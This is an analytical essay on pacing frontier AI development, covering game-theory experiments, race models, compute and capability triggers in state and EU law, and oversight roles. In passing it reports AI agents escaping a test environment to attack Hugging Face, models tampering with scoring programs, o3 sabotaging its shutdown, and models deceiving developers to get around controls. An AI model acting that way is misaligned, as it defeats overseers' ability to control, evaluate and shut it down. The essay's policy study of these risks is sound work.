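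Pacing AI development is in large part a weakest-link problem. If the main danger is that one reckless lab loses control of one system, restraint by four other labs does little good until that lab joins them.

### A danger point that nobody can locate

Some goods have a threshold. A flood wall that is a metre too low may be nearly useless, and a group trying to avoid a tipping point either does enough or fails. If everyone knows where the threshold is and dreads crossing it, that fear can deter them as a penalty would. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett 2012) sets out a treaty model in which "nature herself enforces an agreement".

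Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested in the laboratory how uncertainty about a dangerous threshold affects cooperation. Fear of crossing a known threshold made cooperation almost certain, even when players did not know how bad crossing it would be. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

Two years later, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), by the same pair, tested how the degree of uncertainty about a threshold affects cooperation. The experiment put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every member lost €15. Players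 first announced non-binding pledges, then chose their actual contributions once. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range around 150, and a computerised wheel picked the threshold at the end.

| Threshold | Outcome for ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 were certain to avoid it; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
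| Between 140 and 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 9 had no chance of avoiding it; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between the second row and the third, as Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted. Suppose a group is on course to reach the top of the range and one player holds back a €1 chip. She saves €0.95, which is the €1 minus the €0.05 she would have got back by contributing it. If the range is 10 chips wide, holding back raises the chance of disaster by one in ten, which costs her €1.50 on average, so she is better off contributing. If it is 20 chips wide, the chance rises by one in twenty, which costs her only €0.75, so she is better off keeping the chip. The players are in an assurance game if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips and a prisoner's dilemma if it is wider.

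Other experiments point the same way. In Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and uncertainty generally did harm. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether better information halfway through could help a group succeed, using 240 people who played ten rounds in groups of six. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster on average, compared with 42% for groups told only that it lay between $0 and $240. Some groups received an unexpected warning after five rounds that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–$156 did not help, leaving groups with a 38% chance. Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised contributions in the later rounds and gave groups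 a 61% chance, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement in the odds was not statistically significant. Only two of those ten groups reached $132, the total that guaranteed safety, which required an average of $22 per person.

Mengesha applies these findings to frontier AI and argues that developers who disagree about where unacceptable risk begins will invest too little in precaution. He also writes that uncertainty about the consequences of crossing that threshold makes cooperation collapse, but the 2012 experiment did not find this. The difference matters for open letters, because signers who disagree about whether the danger is a hacking spree or extinction may still be able to cooperate if both would be very harmful. Cooperation is harder when they disagree about which generation of models will be dangerous.

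The comparison has limits. AI researchers dispute whether a threshold exists and how likely it is to lie at any given point, both of which the players knew. A single lab could also cross a danger point while all the others held back, whereas the outcome in the experiments depended on the players' combined contributions. Nobody in the experiments could get rich by crossing the threshold, but a lab may well expect to, which suggests that cooperation on AI is harder than the results imply. Governments' ability to punish others, which the players lacked, may make it easier. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where uncertainty is large, negotiators need enforcement like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

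The experiments support the modest conclusion that fear of an AI danger point will not sustain an agreement if nobody can locate that point, and that research that slightly narrows the uncertainty may not change behaviour at all. The parties can still agree on an artificial line, as the organisers of the Red Lines call suggest, so that everyone has a definite limit to keep to. But crossing that line does not itself cause a catastrophe, so the parties have to provide the deterrent themselves.

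### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

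A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x improves its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cut also adds a risk x of spoiling a victory, which each team achieves with probability 1/n. The gain and the expected loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

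With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster 50% of the time. Five teams each choose 0.2, and it ends in disaster 80% of the time. Halving the enmity, e, to 0.5 lowers the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

More information increases the risk in this model. If the two hostile teams learn both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one-half to two-thirds, because the leader can see how narrow its lead is and drops precautions to protect it. This seems to conflict with Askell and colleagues' claim that companies can build trust by being open about their intentions and actions, but the teams in the model have no agreement to keep and are alarmed by how close their rivals are. An inspector could in principle report that a lab is following a rule without revealing how good its next model will be, though separating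 the two kinds of information may be difficult in practice.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share technology, work on joint projects or merge, since fewer and friendlier competitors usually mean less risk. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2018. If a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level general AI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

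The model has one finishing line and one winner, so it fits a sudden leap in capability better than an industry where several companies sell similar AI systems. Its most useful lesson here is that a developer's fear of its own system produces restraint only if losing to a careful rival seems much better than a disaster. Every team in the model knows that its own system might cause a disaster that would leave it with nothing, yet teams hostile to their rivals still cut corners.

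### Is the AI race a true dilemma?

Slowing down alone is a developer's worst outcome in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. The games differ in whether a developer would rather be the only one racing, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or have everyone slow down, as in an assurance game. People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma often describe only the feature the games share. Axios, for example, used the phrase because any lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat.

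In the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI developers are in a true dilemma because all five of its conditions are present: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff from defecting whatever the others do, an outcome worse for everyone than cooperation, and obstacles to enforcement. He thinks AI is harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons, partly because outsiders can't verify what developers do and because the same systems have economic and military value. He also argues that repeated play won't sustain cooperation, since that requires patient players who can observe each other.

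His main test case is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on controlling such weapons. The case shows how quickly competition can make such talks ineffective, but it is weaker evidence about AI because neither army had much reason to fear its own drones.

Mengesha gives a more ordinary reason to expect a dilemma. A company that moves fast keeps the market share and strategic position it wins, while the benefits of caution are spread across society. The size of this first-mover advantage is uncertain. Askell and colleagues assume a moderate one and call their analysis a pessimistic scenario. They note research finding that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's spending and mistakes.

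The argument for an assurance problem starts from the harm developers might do to themselves. Sam Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Axios also reports that Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026. But by the argument about cheap talk, a lab that planned to race would say much the same. OpenAI's pause in training after the attack is better evidence because the company gave something up, though a short pause doesn't show what it would do with a year's lead at stake.

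In the worked example, suppose racing alone has a payoff of 5 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if there is a disaster, and the other payoffs stay the same. Racing alone is then worse than pacing together if the developer thinks the chance of disaster is above one in five. If the developer counts a disaster as −95, the threshold falls to one in a hundred. Companies may be closer to the first case than their employees are, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

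Developers also differ in how much they fear the risks, and one unworried developer can lead the rest to race. If A would get 3 from racing alone and B would get 5, B races whatever A does. A knows this and races too, although it would have paced with a partner like itself. Evidence that changes B's mind would help, as would a penalty on B for racing. American authorities can penalise American labs, but no authority can penalise both the United States and China. The same race may therefore require fines within a country, and mutual checks and the threat of retaliation between countries.

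A developer's attitude to inspection is some evidence of which game it is playing. In an assurance game, a developer that intends to hold back benefits from letting rivals verify this, because they will keep holding back only if they are confident that it will too. A developer that plans to race while others hold back has a strong reason to refuse inspection. Refusal doesn't prove bad faith, though, because inspections can also expose trade secrets.

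When it is unclear whether the parties face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, Askell and colleagues give a reason to prepare for the prisoner's dilemma, the harder case, because any change that solves it also solves a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. Penalties need an authority to impose them and take time to set up. Checks that reassure the parties are worth starting first, because they are enough in a stag hunt, where the parties only need assurance that others will cooperate, and penalties would also need them to establish who had broken the rule.

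## Writing the obligation, its trigger and its end

Inspectors and courts need a written duty to work from. The drafter has to choose which act the duty covers, what triggers it and when it ends, and these choices limit one another. For instance, a cap on training cannot depend on a test that can only be run after training ends.

### What the duty requires

Disclosure is the lightest duty, and American states have mostly settled for it. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model,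 and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the reasoning as starting with transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 largely copy the Californian text.

The duty to follow a framework constrains a company less than it appears to, because the company sets its own capability thresholds and can relax them as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. California can enforce the company's current framework but cannot stop the company from weakening it.

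The European Union's AI Act requires providers of models it classes as posing "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by having testers attack them, and to reduce the risks they find. But the Act sets no score that a model has to reach before release.

New York came closest to imposing a duty to hold back a release. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such ban. A release ban would not cover models running inside a company, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked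 Hugging Face from a test environment.

Only a limit on training prevents a dangerous model from being created. Neither the EU nor the three states impose one. The 2023 pause letter called for a temporary halt, and a draft treaty on superintelligence would set caps.

A narrower limit would apply to the use of AI in AI research, the subject of *Pacing the Frontier*. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a mild version in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Once automated research passed a danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, defences and wider use of existing AI. This would cost companies less than a full pause. But somebody would have to decide which projects count as risky, and a technique that makes a model easier to control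 often makes it more useful too.

### Training compute

Most frontier AI laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, take a little over three months to perform 10²⁶ operations and about ten days to perform 10²⁵.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them, and only a few companies can make the chips. Developers also know before they start training roughly how much compute they will use. The EU's drafters relied on this advance knowledge, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* shows. A provider has to allocate compute in advance, so it can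 notify the regulator before it crosses the compute threshold.

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's is already in force.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue condition for the full duties | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations | None | The European Commission |
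| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million a year | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology, first due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million a year | The legislature, with advice in yearly reports from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million a year | The legislature, with advice in yearly reports from 2029 |

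In the EU, exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A provider above the threshold can contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

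Compute triggers miss some dangerous systems. Sastry and colleagues warn about specialised models that need little compute but have dangerous capabilities. The state laws count the operations a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not those the finished model uses to answer a question. Using more operations per answer can therefore make a model more capable without bringing it closer to the threshold.

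### How a compute threshold ages

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ has to fall to 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ after t years to keep covering models with the same capability.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold after one year | Threshold after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
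|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

The lowest rate comes from image recognition, where *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year, with a plausible range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year in a January 2025 essay. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combined many tests into a common scale for comparing models, produced higher estimates than earlier work. Threefold a year is a reasonable central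 assumption, but a drafter should also plan for sixfold.

However, a single rate probably won't hold for every model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the improvement came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. A small lab may therefore catch up more slowly than the table implies.

The states' threshold was already old when they adopted it. California used the same 10²⁶ as President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded (DLA Piper, 2025). To cover the same level of capability three years later, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ at the threefold rate, or 4.6 × 10²³ at the sixfold rate.

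A legislature that lowered its threshold that far would cover many models. The EU has a lower tier, with lighter duties, that starts at 10²³. By mid-2025 the research institute Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

Regulators who want to cover only the leading models must instead raise the threshold as those models use more compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said the 10²⁵ threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which cost tens of millions of euros to train and were then made by only a handful of companies. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.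 LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note in which the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, but the Commission had not committed to an update. The threshold in the Act was still 10²⁵ in July.

California has the same unresolved conflict. Its Department of Technology has to recommend changes that keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier", which suggests a higher threshold. But the legislature also found that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and left those to a future law. A drafter could separate the two aims by setting a rising threshold for heavy duties on leading developers and a falling one for a light duty such as registration.

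### Measured capability

A capability trigger is based on the dangerous ability itself, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Companies' own frameworks use this kind of trigger. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. It required safeguards before release for models with High capability, and also during development for those with Critical capability.

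Capability tests also become outdated as models improve. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that a model scored 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. A duty triggered by a score of 50% would have taken effect, but regulators could no longer use the test to tell a strong model from a much stronger one.

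The "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, seems better suited to a trigger. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A law could require extra safeguards for models with a time horizon of, say, 40 hours or more. But in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that level. A correction to its statistical method in March had also lowered recent values by up to 20%, enough to move a model below a legal threshold even though the model itself hadn't changed.

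The result also depends on how the evaluator treats cheating. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks honestly and gets another 20 marked as correct by tampering with the scoring program. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 60% if it counts as success, and METR's 50% mark lies between the two. Counting cheating as failure seems natural for a measure of useful work, but it is less obviously right for a safety trigger, because a model that can cheat its evaluation may be more dangerous than one that cannot. METR described its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Any law that uses such a figure should specify the scoring method as well as the number.

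A duty that starts when a lab finds a dangerous capability also gives labs a reason to test less, since a lab that tests thoroughly will find such capabilities, and take on duties, sooner than one that tests carelessly. Fist and colleagues want policies to avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious labs, and this trigger could easily do that. One remedy is to start the duty unless the developer can rule the capability out, so that careless testing no longer postpones it. Anthropic took this approach in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

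### Revenue, incidents and automated research

Revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply. It is easy to check from accounts and spares university labs, but it has little to do with danger. New York originally covered developers that spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It then switched to California's $500 million revenue test. A start-up with billions from investors and no product would have met the spending test but escapes the full duties under the revenue test, though it still has to publish basic information about its frontier models and report serious incidents.

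The revenue test also takes effect late, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earns $400 million in 2027 and $5 billion in 2028 takes on the full duties only in 2029.

Incident triggers don't require a forecast of what a model might do, but they usually take effect only after the harm. All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death or an injury after a loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify, since nobody died and it is unclear whether breaking out of a test environment amounts to deceiving OpenAI. A drafter who wants to learn from near misses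 has to list them explicitly, for example by including any escape from a test environment.

The share of AI research done by AI is the newest candidate and the least settled. In September 2026, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Another lab could define "led" differently and report half or twice that share for the same work. The share also doesn't show whether the research is speeding up.

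OpenAI's 2025 framework used speed instead. One sign of Critical capability was that a generation's worth of improvement took a fifth of the time it had taken in 2024, for several months running. Speed is easier to verify than a share, but this sign appears only after months of acceleration. Fist and colleagues describe a federal bill from June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require reports on internal models shown to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. That trigger would apply earlier, but the companies would argue over "materially".

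### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment states in advance that if a model can do a specified dangerous thing (the trigger), its developer must have specified safeguards in place before going further. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get that help.

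This lets people who disagree about timing agree on a duty. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who expects it in 2050 can accept the same duty, since the second expects it to require no action for decades. They still have to agree on what the danger looks like and which test would reveal it.

The "then" half of an if-then commitment is often harder to write. The safeguards may not exist when the model arrives, so the commitment needs a fallback, usually to stop work. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A lab in an assurance game would want that exception. Drafters can anticipate it by making the fallback depend on rivals accepting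 the same one, instead of writing an unconditional promise that the lab may later withdraw.

Fist and colleagues propose that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write if-then commitments into its guidelines, with input from US and foreign companies. Developers would then have a common trigger, and none of them could quietly change it.

### Precise rules and broad standards

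Legal scholars call a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations a rule, and a phrase such as "unreasonable risk" a standard. (This sense of "rule" is narrower than Crawford and Ostrom's.) *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court or regulator works out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they are more useful when the same situation comes up often.

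A fixed compute threshold lets developers plan, but it also lets them avoid the obligation by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations when the threshold is 10²⁶. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model may count as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a modification that uses just under 10²⁵ stays below the one-third limit.

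New York's abandoned ban on "unreasonable risk" would have been much harder to game, but a developer would have learned what it meant only after a court case, perhaps several model generations later. Kaplow's reasoning favours standards here, because companies train few frontier models and the models differ a lot. But a standard needs a judge whom the parties accept, and rival governments seldom have one, so they will probably need rules.

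The EU's combination of a compute threshold and a power to designate models is the best of the existing designs. Companies can use the threshold to judge early whether they are likely to be covered, and the Commission can designate models that fall just below it. The design works only if the Commission is willing to use that power and to update the threshold.

### Ending the duty

Drafters tend to neglect the conditions that end an obligation. In the three states, a large developer's full duties lapse if its revenue falls to $500 million or less for a calendar year, regardless of what its models can do.

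Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue at that point that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission has designated a model by its own decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation (*Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, ai-act-law.eu). The designation stands until the Commission decides on the request.

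The calls for a pause are much less complete. The 2023 letter would have let a halt expire after six months whether or not anything had become safer. The superintelligence statement would lift its ban only with scientific agreement and public support, but it names nobody to judge whether those conditions are met. The automatic relaxation that Bengio and his co-authors wanted would need somebody to measure progress with tests that do not go out of date.

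Whether a pause continues or ends by default matters most when the evidence is unclear. If it continues until a panel agrees that training is safe, a few determined sceptics can extend it indefinitely. If it ends on a set date unless the panel renews it, a developer only has to keep the panel divided until then. Drafters who fear an irreversible accident should choose the first default, and those who fear a permanent ban should choose the second. Under the first, they can reduce the risk of a permanent ban by requiring the panel to publish, at the start, the test results that would persuade it to lift the pause.

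## Deciding who is responsible for what

A well-drafted duty achieves little if it falls on someone who cannot carry it out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that responsibilities should follow each party's actual control over a model and its uses, access to information, and ability to respond. The World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing, published the report in November. Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. The contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but no American frontier developer.

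Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage appointments, and the agent deletes patient records. The developer trained the model and knows how it behaved in tests. The hospital decided which databases the agent could change, and its staff will notice the damage first. The developer should therefore be responsible for testing for destructive behaviour, and the hospital for restricting the agent's permissions. The hospital should also tell the developer what went wrong, because only the developer can correct the model for everyone else who uses it. The World Internet Conference proposes much the same split between companies that develop AI and companies that apply it.

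A developer can also lose control of a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies, so its duties have to apply before release.

The principle identifies who can act, but they may not be willing to. A developer has the most control over its model and often the most to lose by withdrawing it. A drafter can give the developer the duty to act, but somebody else has to judge whether it has done so, using information that the developer holds. The World Internet Conference recognises that outsiders can't tell from a company's statements alone whether its safeguards work. Yet it asks companies only to "provide conditions for evaluation", without specifying who may demand an evaluation or setting a deadline. It also treats all companies as one group and gives employees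 and journalists no separate role.

### A map of the actors

The table applies the principle to a longer list of actors. The examples for regulators, institutes and international bodies come from the World Internet Conference's survey of recent steps.

| Actor | Lever | Limit | A use in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures and regulators | Binding duties and penalties | Know less than the companies; powers mostly stop at the border | South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 |
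| AI safety and security institutes | Expert testing of models | Usually cannot compel access or block a release | The UK's institute published findings on more than 30 frontier systems in December 2025 |
| Chip makers | Choose what to build into the hardware | Want to sell chips; cannot see what buyers do with them | Nvidia developed optional software in 2025 that estimates where a chip is |
| Cloud providers | Can cut off a customer's computing power | Promise customers privacy; customers can go elsewhere | Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli military unit in September 2025 |
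| Developers | Can change, restrict or switch off a model | Bear the cost of stopping | Anthropic closed accounts behind a 2025 hacking campaign against about 30 organisations |
| Auditors | Give an opinion that others rely on | Depend on what the company shows them | METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks in October 2025 |
| Insurers | Set the price of cover, or refuse it | Have few past claims to go on | US insurers could exclude generative AI from general liability policies from January 2026, using new standard wording |
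| Independent researchers | Find flaws and publish them | Can mostly test only released models | Palisade Research found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in some tests |
| Employees | Know about unreleased models | Risk their careers; sign confidentiality agreements | Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief against its restructuring in April 2025 |
| Journalists | Publicise what insiders tell them | Cannot compel anyone to answer | The Guardian revealed in August 2025 what the Israeli unit was storing with Microsoft |
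| Campaign groups | Compare promises with conduct, and complain | Need somebody with power to listen | A coalition asked two state attorneys general in April 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring |
| International bodies | Bring states together and agree common terms | Rarely have power over companies | A UN scientific panel published its preliminary report on AI in July 2026 |

The Microsoft case was about surveillance rather than a dangerous model, but it illustrates how a company can control a service without knowing everything about how customers use it. The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft checked its own business records, found support for parts of the story and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, said the Guardian's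 sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments to customers.

The same thing could happen if a customer trained a dangerous model on rented chips. A cloud provider knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, so it can reasonably have a duty to identify large customers, report very large training runs and suspend a customer when a regulator orders it to. But it is poorly placed to judge whether the customer's model is dangerous.

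A safety institute has the expertise to make that judgement but usually lacks the power to act on it. An institute that needs a developer's voluntary cooperation for its next test also has a reason to soften its findings from the last one. Legislators can solve both problems by giving the institute a legal right of access to developers' models and requiring a regulator to respond to its findings.

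Insurers could in principle charge careful labs less, just as they charge less to insure buildings with sprinklers. But they normally set prices from past claims, and there are almost none for large AI disasters. It is easier for insurers to exclude AI from a policy, which leaves them with no financial interest in whether the lab is careful. A drafter therefore shouldn't count on insurance to take the place of a regulator.

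### Police patrols and fire alarms

Calls for a coordinated response often ask researchers and civil society to "raise awareness", a duty too vague for anyone to judge whether they have met it. Political science suggests a more specific job. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can supervise federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by examining a sample of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and they step in when someone complains.

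McCubbins and Schwartz argued that when Congress seemed to neglect oversight, it might have chosen to leave much of the monitoring to the people affected, which is less work for Congress. Those people have a strong reason to notice what hurts them. The theory doesn't explain everything Congress does, since it also carries out a great deal of oversight without being prompted by a complaint.

For AI, fire-alarm oversight, which relies on people to report problems, suits broken promises, concealed incidents and harm to outsiders. It is a poor defence against irreversible harm or a dangerous model that only a company's own staff have seen. Those risks call for patrols, in the form of audits and inspections.

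A fire alarm works only if the person who raises it has access, protection and standing to complain, and someone else is required to respond.

**Access.** Watchdogs need to see a company's safety commitments to check whether it keeps them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. The group could make the allegation only because the framework was public. Researchers also need access to the models. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give some independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them for testing models and publishing the results under agreed conditions.

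In 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. California's SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a person in the company with power to investigate. This protection covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so other employees must rely on general whistleblower law. The Act does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

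Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaches its safety duties. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, but the Act does not give a campaign group standing to sue the developer if its complaint leads to no action. The employees whom the Act protects can sue a developer that retaliates against them.

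California does not require the attorney general to reply to a complaint. Under the EU's stricter whistleblower directive, a national authority normally has seven days to acknowledge a report and three months, or six in justified cases, to tell the whistleblower what it is doing about it. A drafter could adapt this by requiring the regulator to publish, within 90 days, either a decision to investigate or its reasons for declining, and by letting the complainant ask a court to order a reply.

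In the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring, critics took their concerns to officials with the power to act. OpenAI planned to end its founding nonprofit's control of its business. Campaigners and former employees cited the company's published founding documents to argue that this would betray its charitable purpose, and they appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, citing its discussions with civic leaders and the two offices. Outsiders can't tell how much the complaints mattered, but the officials had a legal power that OpenAI could not ignore.

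Anyone can also raise a false alarm, and a rival company has an obvious motive to do so. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines whether legislators give up control when they delegate to experts. The answer depends largely on whether legislators can learn enough from other people to correct the experts. An AI regulator would therefore need staff who can check technical allegations. Requiring complainants to attach evidence would also make alarms more informative.

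### What 24 countries have in place

A World Internet Conference assessment of 24 countries provides some evidence on whether governments could respond to an alarm. It covered 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). The researchers checked each country against 130 yes-or-no items, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, and grouped the items into 22 indicators. Each indicator has five tiers, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D.

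A country's tier depends on which arrangements it has. The researchers count tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They did not calculate overall scores or rank the countries.

| Indicator | What a country needs for tier A | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | National AI standards, membership of the international standards committee on AI, and one supporting arrangement, such as certification | 16 |
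| Taking part in international mechanisms | Participation in multilateral talks and the standards committee, plus one further activity, such as joint testing | 14 |
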